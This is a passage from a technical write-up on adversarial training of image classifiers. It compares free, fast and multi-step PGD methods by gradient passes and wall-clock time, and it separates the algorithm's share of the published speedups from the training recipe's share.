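# Compute-matched comparison of free, fast and multi-step adversarial training

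## What free, fast and multi-step adversarial training do

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to give the right answer even when someone has altered the image slightly to cause a mistake. Such an altered image is called an adversarial example, a term Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that a change too small for a person to notice, if chosen deliberately rather than at random, could switch a network's prediction to almost anything. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues still describe adversarial training as a leading defence in *SORA* (2026). However, it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because the program must make new adversarial examples against the current network at every step. Free and fast adversarial training are two attempts to get the same protection with much less computation.

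### The attack radius and the min-max objective

Comparing defences requires a limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The usual limit applies to each pixel value separately. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, and no entry of $\delta$ may exceed the attack radius $\varepsilon$ in either direction, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by as many as eight levels. (Some papers write this radius as "ε = 8".) *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers chose these radii so that no perturbation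 within them should change the correct label.

Why would such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear model, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. No single input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total grows with $n$, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

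$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and the attack moves every value that way as far as the radius allows. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about one level of an 8-bit image, this changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time.

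Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst loss within the radius in its place:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation attacks each image, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the attacked images. Multi-step, free and fast training all aim at this objective, but they differ in how much computation they use on the inner problem.

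Nobody can solve that inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, because the loss is a bumpy function of thousands of pixel values. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that an approximate answer is good enough. They attacked five test images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives the weight update some theoretical support. It implies that the gradient at the worst-case perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

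### Multi-step training (PGD-AT)

Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in effect applies FGSM in several small steps. The procedure for each minibatch (a group of perhaps 128 training images) is as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$, with every entry uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Repeat $K$ times: $\;\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$.
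3. Update the weights on the result, with learning rate $\tau$: $\;\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\, \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_K), y)$.

Clipping sets any entry outside the radius back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took $K = 7$ steps of size $\alpha = 2/255$ at a radius of 8/255. Each attack step needs its own gradient pass (one forward and one backward pass of the network over the minibatch) and the weight update needs one more, so PGD-$K$ training takes $K+1$ passes where ordinary training takes one. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, call PGD-AT the de facto standard for adversarial training, and methods that use less compute have to match it.

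Testers also use the PGD attack to evaluate the finished network, and they report two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Computing that exactly is intractable, so testers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that exists, so the measured number is only an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used. The two most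 common attacks in work on low-compute adversarial training are PGD-50-10, which is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, and AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard.

### Free training (Free-m)

In PGD-AT, each gradient pass either improves the perturbation or updates the weights, but not both. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, pointed out that the backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the pixel gradient with almost no extra computation. Their algorithm uses both gradients. It sets $\delta = 0$ once, at the start of training, then does the following $m$ times in a row on each minibatch.

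1. Run one forward and backward pass on $x+\delta$ to get both gradients, $g_\theta = \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$ and $g_x = \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$.
2. Update the weights: $\;\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_\theta$.
3. Update the perturbation: $\;\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_x),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon)$.

The algorithm trains on each minibatch $m$ times in a row because a single pass allows only one attack step, which makes a weak attack. It then moves to the next minibatch but keeps the perturbation $\delta$, so each new image starts with the perturbation from the image in the same position of the previous minibatch. To keep the total number of weight updates constant, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by $m$, so a 200-epoch schedule with $m = 8$ becomes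 25 epochs.

Free adversarial training saves compute but makes the attack worse. The step in $\delta$ uses a gradient from before the weight update, so the perturbation is always one update behind the network. The first replay of every minibatch trains on a perturbation made for unrelated images. The steps are also as long as the perturbation radius, four times the step that Mądry and colleagues used, so the search is coarse.

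Raising the replay count $m$ in free training trades clean accuracy for robustness. Shafahi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary training gave 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack. Free training gave 91.45% and 33.92% with $m = 2$, and 85.96% and 46.82% with $m = 8$. Raising $m$ to 10 lowered both numbers.

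### Fast training (FGSM-RS)

Training on single-step attacks predates both methods. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on an even mix of clean and FGSM examples. The approach fell out of favour when stronger attacks appeared. Mądry and colleagues reported that, at large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to them and had no robustness to PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, went back to it because of a puzzle. Free training takes FGSM-sized steps, yet its networks withstand PGD. One difference is the starting point, since free training starts each minibatch from a leftover perturbation and plain FGSM starts from zero. They guessed that any non-zero start would do, and proposed a random one:

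$$\eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big), \qquad \alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon.$$

A normal weight update on $x+\delta$ follows, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$, so each minibatch takes two gradient passes. Fast training does not replay minibatches, and it starts a new perturbation each time. At a radius of 8/255, the step size is 10/255. From a uniform start, this step moves 62.5% of the pixel perturbations to the edge of the radius, and the rest end between a quarter of the radius and the edge, all in the direction of the gradient's sign.

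On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues measured 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 for FGSM training from a zero start, 44.01% from a random start with a step equal to the radius, and 46.06% with the longer step.

It is less clear why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples have to cover the whole region inside the radius, whereas FGSM from zero produces only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by running 10-step PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the normal version, so variety inside the radius does not seem to be the reason. They argue instead that clipping after a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, about 7/255 per pixel value, and that the linear approximation behind FGSM is more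 accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%, with early stopping for both). This supports their explanation and suggests that the random start delays the failure of FGSM training without removing its cause.

### Two kinds of overfitting

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, often within one epoch, the network's accuracy under multi-step attack falls to near zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. In one CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The input gradients at neighbouring points went from almost parallel to almost perpendicular, so a single gradient step no longer pointed towards a damaging perturbation. Clean accuracy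 doesn't reveal the failure, but a short PGD attack on one minibatch of training images does. Free training can fail in the same way, though only at larger radii than plain FGSM training. Researchers were still proposing remedies, such as SORA, in 2026.

Robust overfitting is slower and also affects multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Under 10-step PGD, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images shortly after the first cut and 51.4% by the end, although its loss on the training images kept falling. This happens under the same attack used in training, and checks on the training images cannot reveal it. A PGD-AT baseline that runs to the end of a long schedule can therefore be eight points lower in robust accuracy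 than the same run stopped at its best epoch.

### The speed claims

Shafahi and colleagues claimed in 2019 that free training reaches robustness "comparable" to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while running 7 to 30 times faster than other strong adversarial training methods. On CIFAR-10, their best free model slightly outperformed the 7-step PGD model from Mądry and colleagues, with 46.33% accuracy against 45.53% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, free training reached 31.88% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while training with just two PGD steps reached 36.35%.

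In January 2020, Wong and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 after 6 minutes of training on one GPU. In earlier work, training had taken 10 hours with free training and 80 hours with PGD-AT. On ImageNet they reported 43% robust accuracy after 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training, at 2/255, which is half the radius RobustBench uses. They concluded that FGSM training from a random start is as effective as PGD training. The 6-minute run also used a short learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, which the older runs lacked.

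Dozens of fast methods have followed, and in April 2026 Pan and Yao wrote that a fair comparison among them "remains elusive". The following sections test the 2019 and 2020 claims, starting with how much compute each method uses.

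## Counting the cost of a training run

Nearly all the computation in adversarial training goes into forward and backward passes through the network, so the simplest way to compare two methods is to count gradient passes. Suppose a run goes through a training set of $N$ images $E$ times, in minibatches of $B$ images. It makes

$$G = E \cdot \frac{N}{B} \cdot c$$

gradient passes, where $c$ is the number of passes the method makes on each minibatch it draws. The product $E \cdot c$ is the number of passes per training image. It does not depend on the minibatch size, which makes it the more convenient number to compare.

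### Passes per minibatch

Ordinary training makes one pass on each minibatch, so $c = 1$.

PGD-$K$ training makes one pass for each attack step and one for the weight update, so $c = K+1$. The last pass is necessary because no attack step computes a gradient at the final perturbed image. Fast training (FGSM-RS) is the case $K = 1$, so $c = 2$. Drawing the random start does not use the network and adds almost no compute.

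In Free-$m$ training each replay takes one pass, so $c = m$. The method is "free" only in the sense that it also runs for $1/m$ as many epochs, which keeps $E \cdot c$ the same as in ordinary training. If Free-8 ran for as many epochs as PGD-7, it would need just as much compute.

Some papers omit the "+1". Wong and colleagues describe PGD training with $N$ steps as $N$ times slower than standard training, which understates the compute slightly for seven steps and by half for one step. In their abstract, they describe FGSM training as "no more costly than standard training in practice", but in the body they correctly count one FGSM epoch as two standard ones.

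An epoch-matched comparison trains every method for the same number of epochs. Over 30 epochs, FGSM-RS uses 60 gradient passes per image and PGD-10 uses 330. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same number of gradient passes, or the same training time on the same GPU. With gradient passes matched, FGSM-RS would train for 165 epochs if PGD-10 trained for 30.

### Checking the count against the clock

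Wong and colleagues timed three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network on one RTX 2080 Ti. An epoch took 104.94 seconds for PGD-7, 25.36 for FGSM and 13.08 for free training, a ratio of 8.0 to 1.9 to 1, which is close to the 8 to 2 to 1 expected from the count. They did not time an ordinary epoch, but their free "epoch" is one pass per image, so it stands in for one. They also ran the older public code for PGD-7 and free training on the same GPU. That code trains a different network and took 1,456 and 198 seconds per epoch, about 14 and 15 times as long as in the new set-up, but the ratio between the two is still 7.4.

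The timings that Shafahi and colleagues published for CIFAR-100 allow a finer check, because they include two values of $K$. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 took 2,053 and PGD-7 took 5,157. In both PGD runs, each attack step added about 621 minutes to the 811. An attack step therefore took about 77% as long as an ordinary training step, and PGD-7 took 6.4 times as long as ordinary training, not 8 times. Attack steps may be faster because they need only the pixel gradient, so the software can skip the weight gradients, and because they need no new data or weight update.

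Another pair of training times often appears without its step count. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, IJCAI 2025) cites 45.22 hours for PGD training of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 3.88 hours for ordinary training of the same network, a ratio of 11.7. The figures come from *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which lists 2,713 minutes for PGD-10 and 233 minutes for ordinary training. With ten steps, the expected ratio is 11, and the measured ratio is only 6% higher. A reader who assumes the seven steps of Mądry and colleagues would expect a ratio of 8 and could mistake the difference for a large hidden overhead.

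Zhang and colleagues also timed PGD-3 at 1,134 minutes and PGD-5 at 1,574. Each additional attack step added 220 to 228 minutes, close to the 233 minutes of the whole ordinary run, so an attack step takes about as long as an ordinary training step. The PGD runs also all take extra time equal to about one more pass per image, regardless of the number of attack steps. An additional clean pass to log accuracy or regular attacks on the test set would explain this, but the timings alone are not enough to identify the cause.

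| Timing source | Methods compared | Ratio by passes | Ratio by clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, new code | FGSM / Free-8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Wong and colleagues, new code | PGD-7 / Free-8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Wong and colleagues, older public code | PGD-7 / Free-8 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 / ordinary | 8 | 6.9 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 / ordinary | 3 | 2.5 |
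| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 / ordinary | 8 | 6.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD-3 / ordinary | 4 | 4.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD-5 / ordinary | 6 | 6.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD-10 / ordinary | 11 | 11.6 |

For these plain methods, the pass count predicts the ratio of wall-clock times to within about 22%. That is accurate enough to detect a claimed speedup that is several times too large, but not to rank two methods that differ by 10%.

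### Where the pass count fails

The count assumes that every pass costs about the same. Double backpropagation breaks this assumption, and the best-known method that uses it is GradAlign, the remedy for catastrophic overfitting that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed. GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y),\; \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big),$$

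where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the radius. The penalty is small when the pixel gradients at the two points are parallel, which is the condition under which a single FGSM step works well. It takes two pixel gradients to evaluate, and FGSM needs one of them anyway. A naive count would therefore give GradAlign three passes per minibatch to FGSM's two, a slowdown of 1.5.

Lowering this penalty by changing the weights requires the derivative of a pixel gradient with respect to the weights, and the pixel gradient is itself the output of a backward pass. Christian Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) treats the forward and backward passes, joined end to end, as the forward pass of a network twice as deep. Differentiating that network means going back through the original backward pass and then the original forward pass. Each pixel gradient in the penalty therefore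 takes four passes through the layers, compared with two for an ordinary gradient. The penalty uses two such gradients, which take eight passes, and the weight update on the FGSM example adds two. The total is ten passes, compared with four in FGSM training, which gives a rough slowdown of 2.5. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured about 3 on an NVIDIA V100, and Pan and Yao later found about the same on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet.

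Other methods use passes that take less computation than a full one. Because the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, YOPO, from Zhang and colleagues, runs one full pass, freezes the gradient signal that arrives at the first layer's output, and then updates the perturbation several times using that layer alone. YOPO-5-3 does this five times per minibatch with three updates each, for a total of fifteen updates with five full passes. Assuming the ordinary run lasted 105 epochs, like the PGD runs, an epoch of YOPO-5-3 took 5.4 times as long as an ordinary epoch, and an epoch of YOPO-3-5, which makes three full passes, took 3.4 times as long. In both cases, the fifteen first-layer updates added only about 0.4 of the time of a full pass.

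The compute needed for a pass also depends on image size. Wong and colleagues trained on ImageNet in three phases, moving from small resized images up to full ones. FGSM training used two passes per image throughout, but an epoch took 23 minutes in the first phase and 114 in the last, both in single precision. Counting 15 epochs of two passes each as 30 equal units would therefore be badly wrong.

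The count does not include memory. PGD-AT needs hardly more memory than FGSM training, because its attack steps run one after another and each can overwrite the last. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured 4.47 GB for PGD-AT and 4.56 GB for FGSM-RS. But FGSM-PGI, a single-step method that starts each attack from gradient information kept from earlier iterations, needed 18.57 GB, and FGSM-MEP-CS needed 21.21 GB. Much of the extra memory is due to the size of the dataset, since storing one perturbation for each of the 100,000 training images, at 64 × 64 pixels, three colours and four bytes per value, takes 4.9 GB. FGSM-PGI's extra memory is about three times that.

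Double backpropagation also takes extra memory, because it has to keep the intermediate results of the backward pass. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to cut their ImageNet minibatches from 224 to 180 images in one phase and from 128 to 100 in another, on GPUs with 32 GB of memory. Smaller minibatches mean more weight updates per epoch, so a memory limit can change the training. Teymourian and colleagues plot training time against memory for each method on a single RTX 4090.

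### What clock time mixes together

Clock time captures all of these effects, but it also depends on things unrelated to the algorithm, such as the GPU. The same public code for PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes when Shafahi and colleagues timed it and 4,966 when Wong and colleagues did. Numerical precision also affects clock time, by different amounts for different methods. On ImageNet, switching from single to mixed precision cut the time of free training by 26% and that of FGSM training by 17%, so the ratio of their times in one precision does not carry over to the other.

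Differences in software alone can make one method look faster than another. Zhang and colleagues reported that YOPO reached comparable robustness in 476 GPU minutes, against 667 for the public free-training code. In timing that code, Wong and colleagues assumed 205 epochs including replays, or 205 passes per image. YOPO-5-3 ran for 40 epochs of five full passes, or 200 passes per image, plus the first-layer updates. If Zhang and colleagues kept the public code's schedule, the two runs did nearly the same amount of computation, and most of the time difference probably came from the implementations.

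The least obvious factor is how busy the GPU is. Zhan and colleagues point out that each call to the attack has a fixed overhead for launching GPU programs, allocating memory and synchronising. This overhead takes most of the time when the network is small and the GPU is powerful. On four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, a 10-step attack on a small ResNet-18 took about as long for six minibatches of 128 images as for one. With a large Wide ResNet on a single RTX 4090, the attack time started to grow at an eighth of a minibatch.

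Training time doesn't always track the number of passes per image, and this can distort a comparison in both directions. Bullet Train, which attacks only the 20–40% of images in each minibatch that matter most, does the equivalent of three to five passes, while PGD-10 does eleven. Yet on Zhan and colleagues' hardware, Bullet Train took 173 minutes and PGD-10 took 162. Their own method, Attack Rider, attacks several minibatches in one call, then updates the weights on them one at a time. With six minibatches per call, PGD-10 still made eleven passes per image but took 47 minutes, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged (46.77% against 46.72%). The same change cut the time for N-FGSM, a single-step method with a noisier random start, from 36 minutes to 24. PGD-10 therefore took 4.5 times as long as N-FGSM before the change and about twice as long after it, although the ratio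 of passes per image stayed at 5.5 to 1.

Zhan and colleagues express the gap between counts and clocks in a formula. An attack of $K$ steps does not take $K$ times as long as a weight update, but

$$\frac{K + c_1}{1 + c_2}$$

times as long, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed costs. From step counts alone they estimated a speedup of 4.13 for Attack Rider on PGD-10, and they measured 3.42.

### Why epochs mislead

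The compute needed for an epoch depends on the method. Authors also count free training's epochs in two ways, either as passes through the data or as passes multiplied by $m$, the number of times each minibatch is replayed. Wong and colleagues list 92 epochs for free training on ImageNet with $m = 4$, which they explain as 23 passes. Their 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$ are ten passes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained Free-8 for 96 epochs and the other methods for 30. If the 96 epochs include replays, free training made 96 passes per image, less than a third of PGD-10's 330. If they do not, it made 768, more than twice as many as PGD-10. They built on Wong and colleagues' code, so the lower number is much more likely, but a reader who has only the epoch count cannot tell whether free training used less compute than PGD-10 or more than any other method. Papers can avoid this ambiguity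 by reporting the number of trips through the data and the number of replays separately.

### Costs that reported times leave out

A published training time usually covers one successful run with settings that were already tuned. Wong and colleagues tuned the maximum learning rate for each method, then trained each method for a range of lengths, three times per length, to find the shortest run that reached their target accuracy. Their 6-minute figure covers only the final run. GradAlign has a further setting, the weight of its penalty, which depends on the attack radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion searched for this weight at two radii and interpolated for the rest. The published time leaves out more compute when a method has more settings to tune, and a later section estimates how much compute such a search takes.

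Validation attacks are another omission, and they add proportionally more compute to methods that use less. Pan and Yao hold out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them under PGD-10. Running that attack once per epoch takes about 10,000 image passes. An FGSM-RS epoch on the other 49,000 images takes 98,000, so validation adds about 10%. For PGD-10 training, it adds about 2%.

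The final evaluation can take more compute than the training. PGD-50-10 requires 500 passes per test image, or 5 million on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, unless the software drops images once the attack has succeeded on them. The 15-epoch FGSM training run of Wong and colleagues used 1.5 million passes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion evaluated robust accuracy on 1,000 random test images, which takes a tenth of the compute but gives a noisier result.

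Failed runs also add to the compute total. When Wong and colleagues raised the FGSM step to 16/255, the run took 12 minutes, as long as the successful ones, and ended with 0% robust accuracy. If a fraction $q$ of runs collapses, getting one usable network takes $1/(1-q)$ runs on average. At $q = 1/3$, fast training effectively takes three passes per minibatch instead of two. PGD-AT at the usual radius seldom needs repeat runs.

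### Choosing a measure

Passes per image are the right measure for comparing how much computation algorithms need, provided that the network and image size are the same and the methods use only full passes. They are also usually the only measure that a reader can reconstruct from an old paper. Methods with double backpropagation, partial passes or attacks on part of a minibatch have to be compared by clock time, in one codebase on one GPU at one precision. People with a deadline or a cloud bill also need to know the clock time, but it is useful to them only if it was measured on hardware and software like theirs. Peak memory determines whether a method can run on a given GPU, and at what minibatch size.

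The number of passes through the data is a poor measure of compute, but it matters for overfitting and for setting the learning-rate schedule. The compute used to produce a research result, as opposed to a single network, is the total GPU time, including the search, the validation and the failed runs. Few papers on fast adversarial training report this total.

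## Separating the algorithm's speedup from the training recipe's

A training run gets faster when its algorithm makes fewer gradient passes. It also gets faster when the researcher switches to a smaller network, a shorter schedule or lower numerical precision, and those changes would speed up almost any algorithm. Published speedups for free and fast training mix the two effects in very different proportions. Separating them takes one more run than the headline comparison uses, with the old algorithm and the new recipe. For fast training as a replacement for PGD training,

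$$\frac{T_{\text{PGD, old recipe}}}{T_{\text{FGSM, new recipe}}} = \underbrace{\frac{T_{\text{PGD, old recipe}}}{T_{\text{PGD, new recipe}}}}_{\text{due to the recipe}} \times \underbrace{\frac{T_{\text{PGD, new recipe}}}{T_{\text{FGSM, new recipe}}}}_{\text{due to the algorithm}}$$

where each $T$ is the time needed to reach the same robust accuracy.

### Free training with an unchanged recipe

Shafahi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the hyperparameters of Mądry and colleagues. Because this kept the training recipe almost fixed, their 6.9-fold speedup comes from the algorithm.

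| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-20, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 780 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 46.33% | 785 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 45.53% | 5,418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free-8 | 62.13% | 25.88% | – | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 67.94% | 17.08% | – | 2,053 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 | 59.87% | 22.76% | – | 5,157 |

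The evidence on accuracy is weaker. On CIFAR-10, Free-8 was 0.8 points more accurate than PGD-7 under attack and 1.3 points less accurate on clean images. Five runs of Free-8 by Shafahi and colleagues gave a spread of ±0.19 points in robust accuracy. The 0.8-point lead is too large to be explained by variation between Free-8 runs, but the PGD-7 figure comes from a single model released by Mądry and colleagues, so its spread is unknown.

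The PGD-7 baseline may also have trained for too long. Rice and colleagues later found that a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-100 had 28.1% accuracy under a 10-step attack at its best epoch, but 21.4% at the end of training. The 22.76% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for PGD-7 is close to the end-of-training figure, though the attacks were not identical. Free-8 goes through the data only about 25 times, so it has much less time to overfit. Part of its three-point lead on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from overfitting in the baseline.

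Small changes to the training recipe can shift accuracy by more than the gap between the methods. To compare with YOPO, Shafahi and colleagues retrained Free-10 with a slightly deeper network and minibatches of 256 images. Its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 46.31% to 48.03%, matching YOPO's 47.98%. That gain was twice Free-8's lead over PGD-7.

### The 783-fold speedup on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues changed the algorithm and the training recipe at the same time. On their GPU, their run took 6.34 minutes, while the earlier PGD training took 4,965.71 minutes, 783 times as long.

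Much of the new recipe came from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition for training ordinary classifiers quickly. The recipe included half-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and a cyclic learning-rate schedule, which raises the learning rate linearly from zero to a maximum over the first half of training and lowers it back to zero over the second half. Wong and colleagues also trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the Wide ResNet used in the older runs.

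Wong and colleagues applied this recipe to all three methods and timed the shortest run of each that reached 45% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. The table gives their timings and follows their convention of including replays in free training's epoch count.

| Method | Recipe | Epochs | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | Old | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
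| Free-8 | Old | 205 | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7 | Fast | 10 | 80 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free-8 | Fast | 80 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| FGSM-RS | Fast | 15 | 30 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

The decomposition is then

$$\frac{4965.71}{6.34} = \frac{4965.71}{17.49} \times \frac{17.49}{6.34}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 783 \approx 284 \times 2.8.$$

The recipe accounts for a factor of 284 and the single-step attack for a factor of 2.8.

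The recipe's 284-fold speedup comes from running PGD-7 for about 20 times fewer epochs and making each epoch about 14 times faster. The epochs were faster because of a smaller network, half precision and new software, which Wong and colleagues did not time separately on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, lower precision alone sped up training by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.35. If the gain on CIFAR-10 was similar, the network and the software account for most of the 14-fold speedup.

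The factor of 20 is probably too high, because the old runs' times cover all 205 epochs and nobody checked when those runs first reached 45%. The PGD-AT run of Rice and colleagues was most robust shortly after epoch 100, so an old-recipe run that stopped there would have taken about half the time and ended up more robust. A fairer figure for the recipe's share might therefore be around 140, which is still 50 times the algorithm's share.

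The algorithm also accounts for less of the speedup than the pass count per epoch suggests. An FGSM-RS epoch takes about a quarter of the time of a PGD-7 epoch, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs to reach the target and PGD-7 needed 10. FGSM-RS therefore used 30 passes per image and PGD-7 used 80, a ratio of 2.7, which is close to the measured 2.8.

These minimum lengths may be rough. All three (10, 15 and 80) are multiples of five, and if Wong and colleagues tried lengths only in steps of five epochs, the true minimum could be anywhere from 6 to 10 for PGD-7 and from 11 to 15 for FGSM-RS. The algorithm's factor would then lie between about 1.7 and 3.8, and no value in that range is comparable to the recipe's factor.

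#### What happened to free training's advantage

With the old recipe, free training was 7.4 times faster than PGD-7 on the same GPU. With the new recipe, the two took almost the same time, 17.44 and 17.49 minutes. Wong and colleagues explain that free training benefits less from the cyclic schedule. Its epochs fell from 205 to 80, while PGD-7's fell from 205 to 10.

Free-8's 80 epochs amount to ten trips through the training set, the same number PGD-7 made. Both methods spend eight passes on each minibatch, but PGD-7 uses them to make one weight update, while Free-8 makes eight updates on weaker perturbations. At this target, the two methods used the same number of passes. In 2019, the NeurIPS reviewer who asked for error bars raised a related doubt, saying that a larger $m$ is free only while $m$ is less than the total number of epochs, and that such methods presumably would not converge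 well in very few epochs.

#### The order of the steps

How much of the speedup is credited to the recipe and how much to the algorithm depends on which is changed first. Wong and colleagues did not run FGSM-RS with the old recipe. By pass count it would have been about four times faster than PGD-7, but it might well not have produced a robust network. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), fast training works only with a cyclic schedule and a limited number of epochs, and long runs still end in catastrophic overfitting. FGSM-RS therefore depends on the fast recipe, while PGD-7 can use either, so PGD-7 is the natural choice for comparing the old runs with the new ones.

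### How the 45% target shapes the result

Wong and colleagues measured time-to-accuracy. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) defines this as the time a system takes to reach a target accuracy, close to the state of the art, on held-out data. The high target matters because a method that improves quickly and then levels off can reach a low target first.

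Wong and colleagues chose 45% because earlier work had reached that level. Mądry and colleagues' network had 45.80% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the free network had 46.33% with ten restarts. Both figures come from the old recipe, however, and the new recipe made PGD-7 considerably more robust. The same paper contains a second set of runs, longer than the minimum, all with the fast recipe and all under PGD-50-10:

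| Method | Epochs | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 30 | 60 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Free-8 | 96 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 320 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

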